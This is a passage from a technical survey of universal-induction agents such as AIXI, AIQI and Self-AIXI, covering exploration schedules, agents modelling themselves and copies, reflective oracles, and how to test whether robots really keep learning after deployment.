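For their experiments, Kim and Lee replaced the ideal mixture with context tree weighting to make AIQI-CTW. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, which uses the same kind of predictor but plans by tree search. They ran both agents on Kuhn poker, the 4 × 4 grid, and rock-paper-scissors against the biased opponent, with eight random seeds each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time in all three.

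This advantage comes from quick decisions. AIQI-CTW also ran for 100,000 steps, while Kim and Lee shortened the planner's runs to 10,000 to keep them manageable. They also cut its search in the grid to 40 simulations per decision. In the grid and Kuhn poker, the planner got much less experience than it had needed for near-optimal play in its original tests. Kim and Lee note that it can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computing.

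Exploration also affected the comparison. In rock-paper-scissors, the planner kept its original slow exploration schedule and was still acting almost entirely at random when its learning period ended at step 5,000. AIQI-CTW's exploration rate took about 46,000 steps to fall to its minimum of 1 per cent.

Equal computing time is a fair standard in a simulator, where an extra step takes almost no time. A physical robot that needs a second for every movement can plan during each one, and 90,000 extra steps would take it 25 hours. Its designer would want to compare the agents at equal experience, after running both long enough to learn. The experiments also used only 9 or 13 levels of return and a period equal to the horizon. These settings fall outside the theorem, so the results do not test its guarantee.

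### Exploration in a changing world

Exploring less over time saves reward in a stable world but makes later changes harder to notice. Suppose the right door is empty at first and later starts to give a reward of 1, while the left door still gives 0.6. The robot picks a random door with the probability shown in the table, and otherwise takes the left one, until it finds a reward behind the right one. The table also gives the median delay before the robot notices the change and the reward it would lose by exploring over a million steps if the right door stayed empty.

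| Exploration rate at step $t$ | Delay after a change at step 10,000 | Delay after a change at step 1,000,000 | Cost over a million steps without a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1/t$ | 30,000 steps | 3,000,000 steps | 4 |
| $1/\sqrt t$ | 140 steps | 1,400 steps | 600 |
| $0.999\times0.9999^t$ | 4 steps | Practically never notices | 3,000 |
| Always 1 per cent | 140 steps | 140 steps | 3,000 |

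The third row shows AIQI-CTW's schedule without its 1 per cent minimum. The robot explores heavily at the start and then effectively stops, so it loses as much to exploration as it does with the constant rate but cannot detect a late change. With a rate of $1/t$, the typical delay is three times the robot's age at the time of the change.

An agent that explores at a declining rate can also miss events that are rare from the start, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If the right door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a robot that explores at a rate of $1/t$ has a 58 per cent chance of never finding it open, even with unlimited time. BayesExp and Inq keep their guarantees in such worlds because they treat a computable rule of change as another hypothesis. But the guarantees do not limit how long the agents can take to notice a particular change.

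A designer can also build the possibility of change into the model and let the agent plan when to look again. Suppose the robot knows that at each step, with probability 0.001, a fair coin flip decides again whether the right door holds a reward. After finding the door empty, the robot assigns probability $\tfrac12(1-0.999^n)$ to the door holding a reward $n$ steps later. After roughly 300 steps, this probability is high enough to justify another look, so the robot checks about once every 300 steps without any random exploration.

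The agent in Cohen and colleagues' example gave up because its prior made a change less likely as time passed. The robot keeps checking because it considers a change equally likely at every step. Checking loses it about 0.002 reward per step while the door is empty, and it takes about 150 steps on average to notice that the door has started to give reward. Exploring at random on 1 per cent of steps loses 0.003 per step and takes 200 steps on average. The robot does better on both measures, provided that its assumed rate of change is about right and looking behind the door can't do lasting harm.

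## Decide how the agent models itself and other learners

An agent that explores gets data about the results of its actions, but it must also decide whether the actions themselves carry information about the world. It can treat an action as an intervention, which provides no information until the next percept arrives, or as evidence that its hypotheses must account for along with the percepts. The choice matters most when an agent learns from recordings of others or meets agents that resemble it.

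### Actions as interventions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues for treating actions as interventions. Each hypothesis in Ortega's framework is a program that generates a complete history, actions included. After $t$ steps, the weight of program $p$ is proportional to

$$w_p\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(x_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k),$$

where $w_p$ is its prior weight and $\nu_p$ the probability it gives to percept $x_k$ after the earlier history $h_{<k}$ and action $a_k$. The product leaves out the probabilities that the program gave to the agent's own actions.

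Suppose two programs make the same predictions about the world, but one presses a red button 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The agent gives them equal weight and draws its actions from the mixture. If it counted its actions as evidence, one press of the red button would raise the first program's weight to 90 per cent, and a second to 98.8 per cent. The agent would soon be almost certain of one program without having learned anything about the world. Under Ortega's rule, both weights stay at 50 per cent.

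The mistake is more harmful when a program links actions to hidden facts, as with the expert who usually opens the door with gold behind it. Suppose there are two doors, the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and finding the gold gives a reward of 1. An agent that treats its own choice as the expert's expects gold with probability 0.9 behind whichever door it considers, when the true chance is 0.5. If it could find out where the gold is by giving up 0.2 of reward, it would refuse, because it expects 0.9 without looking and 0.8 with looking. Looking would raise its true expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8. A network trained only on recordings of the expert can learn the same false link. Its designer can weaken the link by adding recordings of an agent that chose doors without knowing where the gold was.

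Ortega's agent does not maximise reward. It draws a program according to the current weights and takes the action that this program would generate, so it continues whatever pattern it has found. Imagine an operator and a robot working through a list of tasks, with a hidden coin flip deciding who does each one. Ortega compares the robot's action with the one the operator would have taken in its place. If the operator's behaviour is deterministic, the expected number of mismatches is at most

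$$r\,\ln\frac1w,$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the program that generates the operator's actions and the rest of the world. The factor $r$ is the largest ratio between the robot's chance of getting a task and the operator's. With a 100-bit program and a fair coin, the bound is 69 mismatches. If the robot gets nine tasks in ten, it is 624.

The bound holds only if the coin flip doesn't depend on what the operator would do and the robot can't tell in advance who will get the task. An operator who demonstrates only the easy tasks breaks the first condition. Ortega makes no claim about reward or safety, and a robot that perfectly imitates a careless operator satisfies the bound.

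### Actions as evidence

The most direct way to treat actions as evidence is to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts with the universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the agent that plans with these predictions joint AIXI. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to programs that would have predicted that action. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it indicates about the world, whereas causal decision theory counts only the action's effects.

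Many researchers had assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it. They consider a very simple world in which each action is a single bit and the percept is a reward equal to that bit. They show that for some sequence of actions, the mixture's probability for the correct percept does not converge to one, even though the rule is obvious to a person. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule for any sequence of actions, because its mixture contains the copying environment and weights it only by how well it predicts percepts.

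Because some programs stop printing, the mixture's forecasts can add up to less than one. Normalisation rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001, and the remaining 0.399 belongs to programs that print nothing further. Normalisation raises the forecast for the correct bit to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that normalised forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. They expect that this does not hold in random environments, but the question is open.

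In both results, an adversary can choose the actions. The harmful sequence in the copying world cannot be computable, so a robot that runs an ordinary deterministic program would never produce it. Joint AIXI is not computable, however, and its actions do not come from any hypothesis in its mixture. Nobody has proved that it produces a harmful sequence, or that it avoids them and learns to behave well. The positive result covers only forecasts and sets no limit on how long they take to become accurate.

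Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention a third mixture, which uses essentially Ortega's rule. Its hypotheses generate both actions and percepts, but only the percepts change the hypotheses' weights. It dominates the mixtures of both AIXI and joint AIXI, so it learns the copying world for any sequence of actions. This mixture looks like the safer default for a robot that learns partly from demonstrations.

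### Why AIXI cannot predict another AIXI

Suppose two identical robots meet in a corridor every morning and can pass only if they choose different walls. Each counts how often the other has chosen each wall, picks the one the other has used less, and takes the north wall in a tie. Both go north on the first day, south on the second and north on the third, so they collide every day. The counts make the other robot look like a fair coin, although it alternates between the walls. A model that included the other robot's counting rule would predict every move.

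AIXI's mixture contains that counting rule and every other computable way of learning, but not AIXI itself. An environment belongs to the mixture only if a program can approximate its probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall. A program approximating AIXI's choice might first rate north higher and later south, but it could not then lower the probability it had assigned to north. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's hypotheses, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

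Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding AIXI to the class of hypotheses does not help. If one agent adds another's policy to its hypotheses, its forecasts change, and so does its best policy. The other agent then has to add that new policy, which changes its own behaviour in turn. So the class has to be large enough from the start to contain the agents that use it.

### Damage to the agent itself

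Critics of AIXI object that it cannot foresee damage to its own hardware. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game through buttons and does not expect it to directly alter their brain. But a real robot's computation happens inside the world and can break down there.

An ordinary environment can still represent the effects of damage by ignoring the agent's actions after an accident and making the robot move as a broken one would. But it is hard to give this hypothesis enough weight. Suppose one program always lets the agent's actions control the robot, and another is 20 bits longer because it makes an exception for a crushed processor. AIXI gives the second about a millionth of the weight of the first. The two make the same predictions until the processor is crushed, so no earlier experience changes the ratio of their weights. Minor accidents that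 the robot survives could favour a more general hypothesis about damage.

One reply from AIXI researchers relies on programs that stop printing. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), earlier work by Martin and colleagues treats the probability lost to these programs as the agent's chance of dying. In AIXI's calculations, dying has the same effect as moving to a state where every reward is zero forever. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so AIXI would play safe if it knew these rules.

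This reply has two weaknesses. First, an agent with negative rewards prefers death, because death's reward of zero is higher. If both actions gave a reward of −1, the safe action would have a value of −1 and the risky one −1/3. Second, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches real danger. A program may stop printing because it is stuck in a loop, which is unrelated to the danger a robot faces as it approaches a staircase. They find it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

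Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and world in their 2012 work on space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, so the world can overwrite any part of it. This agent is much like the one made of cells for which Lewandowski and colleagues defined interactivity. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

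### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Giving programs an ordinary oracle doesn't solve AIXI's problem, because an agent that plans over all programs with that oracle is usually too complex for any of them to compute. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?"

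A program can ask the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be false. The oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly the threshold $p$, which is one half here. If it answers with a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, as the rule requires.

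Two identical robots in the corridor face the same problem if each predicts which wall the other will choose and takes the opposite one. They run the same program on the same input, so each is predicting its own choice. The only consistent solution is for both to choose at random. They then pass each other on half of all mornings, which is still better than the two robots that counted.

An agent can also use the oracle to measure a probability to within about 0.001 by asking ten questions, each of which halves the range of possible values. An AIXI that mixes over all programs with access to the oracle can therefore use that same oracle to calculate its forecasts and choose its actions. Because it is one of these programs, its hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of its kind.

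If a program never finishes, the oracle must still behave as if the program had output 0 or 1, but the split of probability between the two is arbitrary. Meulemans and colleagues note that this choice does not affect the convergence theorem or the error bound for computable worlds.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans as if it will make the best choice at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its later choices instead. It has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies that it might be following. It learns $\zeta$ from its own past actions and then chooses

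$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $Q_{\xi,\zeta}$ is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts.

Looking only one step ahead in this way can eventually amount to planning many steps ahead. The agent first improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. Once $\zeta$ has learned to predict that improvement, the agent's next improvement builds on it. Under certain conditions, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

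A self-model could also help with hardware damage. Suppose a robot can do a cool job with a reward of 0.6 per step, or a hot job with a reward of 1 that permanently overheats its processor. After overheating, the robot chooses at random at every step between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that expects to choose well later values the hot job at 1. If Self-AIXI has learned how the robot acts when hot, it values the hot job at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It then prefers the cool job, which is worth 0.6 if it expects to keep doing that job. However, the robot needs earlier experience of overheating to learn this, and the theorems about Self-AIXI assume that its rule always chooses the actions, which isn't true when the processor is failing.

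Convergence to AIXI requires $\zeta$ to contain Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues did not show how to build such a mixture, but reflective oracles make it possible. Their proof also assumes that the agent's self-model is not much further from the best plan after an arbitrary action than after the actions it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues report that universal mixtures over joint histories violate a version of this condition. They instead lengthen the agent's lookahead without limit as it gets older, which makes the condition unnecessary.

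### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about the world only from its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two by making each hypothesis a universe, a rule that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent multiplies each universe's weight by the probability that universe gave to the action taken, then by the probability it gave to the percept that followed. The mixture of universes must give every action a positive probability, because the forecast after a zero-probability action would be undefined.

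If the prior contains the true universe (a grain of truth), the convergence theorem now covers the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Changing the prior therefore also changes the universe that the prior has to contain. AIQI's return predictors have the same circularity.

Hypotheses about whole universes can exploit similarities between agents. Suppose a robot and another machine run the same 1,000-bit controller. Describing both takes about 1,000 bits in a universe that reuses the controller, but about 2,000 with separate models of self and world, so the bound on total log-loss is about 1,000 bits lower for the whole-universe hypothesis. These are only upper bounds, and the bound can be worse for a universe whose agents differ. The joint mixture never predicts worse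 than separate ones when averaged over universes according to the prior.

The agent in this framework treats its own actions as evidence when it plans. Meulemans and colleagues favor this approach because it allows new kinds of cooperation and because it fits large pretrained models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily separate causes from correlations. The second reason is convenience, and such a model can still treat its own choice as an expert's.

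### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets a reward of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. So an agent defects if it treats its choice as an intervention and maximizes only its own reward.

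If the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 1. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's cooperates if it knows the other is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that are unsure whether the other is a copy, play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other following an independently drawn policy.

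Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the share of policies that would have defected in every round so far falls to 50 per cent after one round, 30 after two, 20 after three and 15 after four. The table shows the beliefs and expected rewards of two agents that really are copies.

| Rounds in which both defected | Probability of a copy | Expected reward from cooperating | Expected reward from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
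| 0 | 20% | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 56% | 1.33 | 1.22 |

In the first row, cooperating earns 2 from a copy and an average of 1 from a stranger, who cooperates half the time. Defecting earns 1 from a copy and an average of 2 from a stranger. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when the probability of facing a copy is more than one half. These two agents defect three times and then cooperate forever.

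The outcome depends heavily on the prior. If 30 per cent of policies always defect, the probability of a copy never rises above 45 per cent, and the same two agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that preferring simpler hypotheses supports a high $\alpha$, because two identical agents take about half as many bits to describe as two different ones. But an agent that mistakes a stranger for its copy may cooperate and get 0 while the stranger gets 3.

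Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian agent can cooperate without evidential reasoning if its hypotheses include an environment in which the other player copies its current move. The agent falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's, but its forecasts are accurate as long as both cooperate. The agent cannot tell from the history alone that this belief is wrong and that the other player is a copy of itself.

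### Other learners as a source of change

Standard reinforcement learning struggles with other learning agents because they are a non-stationary part of the world. Some methods anticipate how other agents will learn, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that these methods often assume the other agents don't anticipate learning in the same way.

A Bayesian mixture doesn't have to assume that other agents stay the same if it has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives nonzero prior probability to the true environment, including the other agents. The other agent's learning rule is then part of a hypothesis, so the forecasts include how that agent will change. For example, an agent can learn that its opponent repeats whatever worked last time. It can also use its model of itself to predict how a similar agent will behave in a situation neither has met before.

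In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games between Bayesian players who know their own rewards and see every move. They proved that if each player's beliefs have a grain of truth, the players learn to forecast accurately, and play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that count their own actions as evidence, but their agents approach a different kind of equilibrium, which allows copies of an agent to cooperate.

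The guarantee is much weaker when agents have to learn what rewards their actions bring or cannot see everything the others do. Each agent's beliefs then need to match only what happens under the policies the agents actually follow. For any set of deterministic policies, Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs under which every agent considers its own policy optimal and never sees evidence to the contrary. These beliefs work like a dogmatic prior, so learning about other agents does not remove the need to explore. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling to such agents.

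### What stays uncomputable

No program can act as a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that one such oracle is limit computable, so a program can keep improving its answers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious advantage of reflective AIXI because it implies an algorithm that a user can stop at any time for its current best action. They acknowledge that the theory assumes unlimited computing, so it is unclear how it applies to an agent that improves its own program.

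Meulemans and colleagues propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles. It answers queries about the forecasts of a single universal mixture, and the hypotheses in that mixture can themselves query the inductor. Programs that never finish add nothing to these forecasts, which removes the arbitrary feature of reflective oracles. However, all agents must share one prior. Each agent can also make only a limited number of queries per action, so none can plan over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists, but it may not be unique.

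A robot has to use a computable approximation, and Ortega cites a result that limits what any such approximation can do. An agent that succeeds against every program of up to $n$ bits must itself have a program whose length grows in proportion to $n$. The designer therefore has to decide which other agents the robot is likely to meet and make sure the robot's model can represent how they learn.

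## Run and test the agent on real sensors and motors

A robot's percepts are far larger than those in any test of MC-AIXI-CTW, and its world keeps changing while it computes. Much of what researchers call robot learning happens before the robot starts work, or between working sessions, on data that people collected. To judge a claim of success, we need to know what the robot learned after it started work, whose data it learned from, and which competing methods it outperformed.

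### The data rate of one camera

In Pacman, the largest test that Veness and colleagues ran, the percept took up 24 of the 26 bits in each step, as many as a colour camera typically uses for one pixel. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that watches Atari games through an ordinary webcam and plays them by moving a joystick. The webcam captures 1280 × 720 pixels 30 times a second. At 24 bits per pixel, that is about 664 million bits per second, and one frame contains as many bits as 921,600 Pacman percepts.

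| Percept | Bits per step | Context-tree nodes to update per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pacman | 24 | 2,600 |
| Camera frame shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels | 393,000 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Full camera frame | 22 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

The last column shows how much work factored context tree weighting would need for each percept. Each bit's tree also uses the earlier bits of the same percept, so the work grows with the square of the percept's size. The 96 bits of history would cover four pixels of the previous frame.

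The agent in *Physical Atari* receives the shrunken frame, which has 56 times fewer bits than the full-size one. It also stores past frames to train on them again. Storing five and a half hours of play, about 600,000 frames, would take 29 gigabytes at the small size and 1.7 terabytes at full size.

The robot's joystick responds about 165 milliseconds, or five frames, after an image appears, not counting the network's computing time. The percept that follows an action therefore doesn't yet show the action's effect, and a learner that uses only its latest action will credit the wrong action. To avoid this, Javed and colleagues feed the network a running average of recent actions along with the image.

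### Predicting pixels or predicting a representation

Log-loss counts every bit of an image equally, whether or not it matters for action. Suppose a cup near the edge of a table has an even chance of falling. Knowing whether it will fall saves one bit. A slightly better model of the carpet's texture, which saves a thousandth of a bit per pixel, saves 922 bits on every frame. A network with limited capacity will therefore tend to learn the carpet's texture, although the robot only needs to predict what the cup will do.

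Hutter's feature maps avoided this by never predicting the raw observation. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, do something similar with neural networks. An encoder $E$ turns each frame $o_t$ into a list of numbers, $z_t=E(o_t)$. A predictor $P$ then forecasts the next list from the earlier ones and the action, and training reduces the error

$$\big\|P(z_{\le t},a_t)-E(o_{t+1})\big\|.$$

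The encoder can leave out an unpredictable texture, because including it would only raise the error. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every frame the same numbers. Researchers call this collapse, and it resembles the map with a single state, whose state sequence took no bits to encode. Training therefore needs a safeguard that keeps the numbers for different frames distinct.

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that prediction rather than reconstruction makes a video model's internal representation relevant to action. The survey also reports that planning in a representation takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for planning by generating pixels under comparable conditions. Sixteen seconds is still 480 camera frames, so a robot can plan this way only when little happens in the meantime.

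An encoder keeps what was useful for prediction in its training videos, which may not be what a particular robot needs. For example, a small green light may show that the charger works. If the encoder drops the light, further training of the predictor can't bring it back. The designer could retrain the encoder on the robot's own images, but *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) points out that most methods for learning representations in reinforcement learning need a large store of past data. Learning representations from a live stream is still an open problem.

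### Four checks for a claim of success

An agent can keep learning after deployment without changing its weights. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot's network with fixed weights improves by using its record of actions and rewards as context.

Does it choose its own data? An agent that learns only from other people's recordings cannot test its own doubtful beliefs.

To test whether an agent can learn, the data stream must change in ways absent from training. A robot that works well in a new kitchen from the first minute has generalised from old data, which is valuable but is not evidence that it can learn.

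The agent should beat both a frozen copy of itself and a simple tracker, with all three scored at every step. Comparing it with the frozen copy shows whether the learning helped, and comparing it with the tracker shows whether a method that needs much less computation would have helped as much.

For predictions, all three can run on the same stream. Each must give its forecast before the percept arrives, and may learn from it only afterwards. If $\rho_t$ is the learner at step $t$ and $\rho_0$ its copy from the moment of deployment, learning has saved

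$$G_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\rho_t(x_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)}{\rho_0(x_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)}$$

bits after $n$ steps. Replacing $\rho_0$ with the tracker gives the second comparison. The frozen copy here still sees the history, so $G_n$ measures only the benefit of changing the weights. To measure learning in context, the designer has to clear the copy's history at intervals.

Suppose a sensor reports whether a robot's wheels slip. During 1,000 training steps, the wheels slipped 10 per cent of the time. After deployment, the robot spends 500 steps on the same floor and then 500 on a new one, where the wheels slip 90 per cent of the time. The learner is a KT estimator that keeps all its counts, and the tracker is a KT estimator that multiplies its counts by 0.98 at each step.

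| Predictor | Log-loss on the old floor, in bits | Log-loss on the new floor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen copy | 235 | 1,502 | 1,737 |
| Learner | 235 | 1,059 | 1,294 |
| Tracker | 238 | 295 | 533 |

The learner saves 443 bits compared with its frozen copy, but the tracker, which stores two numbers, saves 761 bits more than the learner does. Comparing the learner only with its frozen copy would have made it look like a success.

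Systems with different encoders must predict the same quantities in this test, because prediction errors in different representations are not comparable. Contact, slipping and reward are suitable because every system can predict them.

Comparing the learner's reward with a frozen copy's requires separate runs, since the copy would act differently and so receive different percepts. The fair measure is the average reward per step since deployment, which Javed and colleagues also use. Suppose a learner earns 0.4 per step for 1,000 steps while it adapts and 0.8 afterwards, and the frozen copy always earns 0.6. A test run only after the learner has adapted would show it earning more per step than the copy, but its average since deployment does not catch up until step 2,000.

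The number of trials matters too. If two policies get 20 trials each and both succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference is 16 percentage points, so a gain of 20 points could easily be luck.

### Planning with a frozen video model

Each of the robot systems below has some parts of universal induction, but none implements all of it. They have no prior over all computable explanations, and each relies on one or a few trained networks.

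*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an encoder with up to a billion parameters that learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on a small set of robot data. This network predicts the representation of the next frame from those of earlier frames and the robot's action. The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, compares the predicted results of different actions, carries out the start of the best plan and then plans again.

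V-JEPA 2-AC thus has two of AIXI's three parts. It makes predictions that depend on the action and searches over possible futures, but it does not revise its predictor as percepts arrive. It fails the first check by design, and it did not choose its training data. It serves as the frozen copy in the fourth check.

### Practising in imagination

Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model, does revise its predictor. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which Dreamer acts in the real environment with its current policy, updates its world model from the result, and then improves the policy on imagined sequences that the model generates in its own representation. Dreamer chooses actions quickly because it uses a trained policy instead of AIXI's search. According to *World Models* (2026), a version called DayDreamer worked on real wheeled,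 four-legged and arm robots despite noise and delays.

A recent system of this type learns much less from the robot itself. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), people operated a robot arm by remote control for six hours, and a Dreamer-style world model learned from the recordings and then stayed fixed. A basic policy learned from 100 demonstrations of each of seven tasks and also stayed fixed. The system then learned to steer this policy by practicing inside the world model. It learned three tasks in turn and rehearsed the earlier ones to avoid forgetting them.

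On the real arm, the basic policy succeeded in 50 to 55 per cent of attempts, and steering raised this by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points on the three tasks. The system beat a frozen copy without spending any robot time on learning. However, people chose all of its data, and the three tasks were among the seven in the demonstrations. If a drawer began to stick, the world model would still predict that it slides smoothly, and more training inside the model would not correct the error.

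### Practice in rounds

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence improved a robot model with its own experience, using a method they call RECAP. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then attempted a task many times while people recorded whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

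A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success by assigning a probability to each of 201 levels. This resembles AIQI's return prediction, except that AIQI makes a separate forecast for each possible action. RECAP instead judges an action afterwards by the change in the prediction. If the network predicted 100 more steps, and 20 steps later predicts 60, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the forecast. The policy trains on all attempts, good and bad, with an extra input that marks which actions did better than expected. When the robot is working, the designer sets that input to "better".

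On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Successes per hour is a good measure because slow and failed attempts both lower it. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. But the retraining took place between rounds, so a robot whose gripper wore out during a shift would have to wait until the next round of retraining to adapt.

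The company's later releases follow the same pattern. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), announced in October, lets customers upload data, retrain a model on the company's computers and run the result over the internet. Another approach is to reduce how much a robot needs to learn while working. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a model that recombines skills to use new kitchen appliances and that enabled a robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. The company calls these results the first signs of such an ability.

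### Learning on the robot itself

The joystick robot in *Physical Atari* comes closest to the loop followed by the ideal agent in universal induction. It starts without demonstrations or a simulator. Through its camera, it reads rewards of −1, 0 or 1 from markers beside the game on the screen. Its network estimates the value of actions, as AIQI does, and the robot takes a random action at a fixed rate of one choice in 64. It updates the network's weights after every fourth frame, using four recent experiences and twelve older ones.

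The robot learned all six games that Javed and colleagues tried. The runs took about five and a half hours each and 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. A safety reflex helped make this possible. If a motor draws too much current, the software stops it and cuts its power for a millisecond, whatever the agent commands. The reflex prevents one kind of lasting damage without a mentor, because the designers knew in advance what the damage would look like.

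After the agent had learned for six hours, the researchers moved its stored policies to a second robot of identical construction. Performance fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The researchers let the agent continue learning on the second robot in two games, and its performance improved.

Given this experiment, the learner and its frozen copy should take turns on each robot in the reward comparison above. If each keeps its own robot, the difference between the robots may outweigh the effect of learning.

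*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues, 2026) tested larger changes, but only in simulation. After a four-legged robot had learned to walk to a goal, one of its legs stopped moving, the floor became slippery, or the goals began appearing in different places. The robot updated its network at every step using only its latest experience, which it then discarded. Its inputs were a few dozen numbers giving its speed, its goal, and the positions and speeds of its joints.

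Learning raised the success rate by up to 90 per cent over the original policy. The choice of training algorithm mattered a great deal because a single noisy update can ruin a policy. Two remedies for loss of plasticity sometimes helped. Results with robot arms were less stable and declined over time. Vitchutripop and colleagues measured success every 10,000 steps in separate trials with learning switched off, so the success rate does not include falls between these tests.

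| System | Learns after deployment | Chooses its own data | Change absent from training | Result against a frozen copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | No | No | Not a test of learning | It is the frozen copy |
| Steering in a fixed world model | Between tasks | No | No | 20 to 40 points better |
| RECAP | Between rounds | Partly | New homes and objects | Up to twice the successes per hour, or more |
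| Joystick robot | Every fourth frame | Yes | A second body | Improved after the change, in two games |
| Simulated walker | Every step | Yes | Broken leg, slippery floor, new goals | Up to 90 per cent better |

None of these tests includes a simple tracker. For the joystick robot in its new body, the tracker could be a fixed policy plus one adjustable number that shifts the timing of every movement. If a small timing mismatch causes most of the loss in Pong, this tracker might recover much of that loss.

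### General-purpose models in unfamiliar worlds

Large general-purpose models have also begun to control robots. In the RoboDojo benchmark, a model operates a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 29.8 and the earlier Fable 5.1 27.6. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model controlled real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and that its skills extend to tasks it was not explicitly trained on.

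These scores measure how well a model performs a task, whereas ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how efficiently a model learns one. The model plays turn-based games and has to find out the rules and the goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent. Every action counts towards the score, including exploratory ones.

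At launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports very different scores for early December.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's own memory functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

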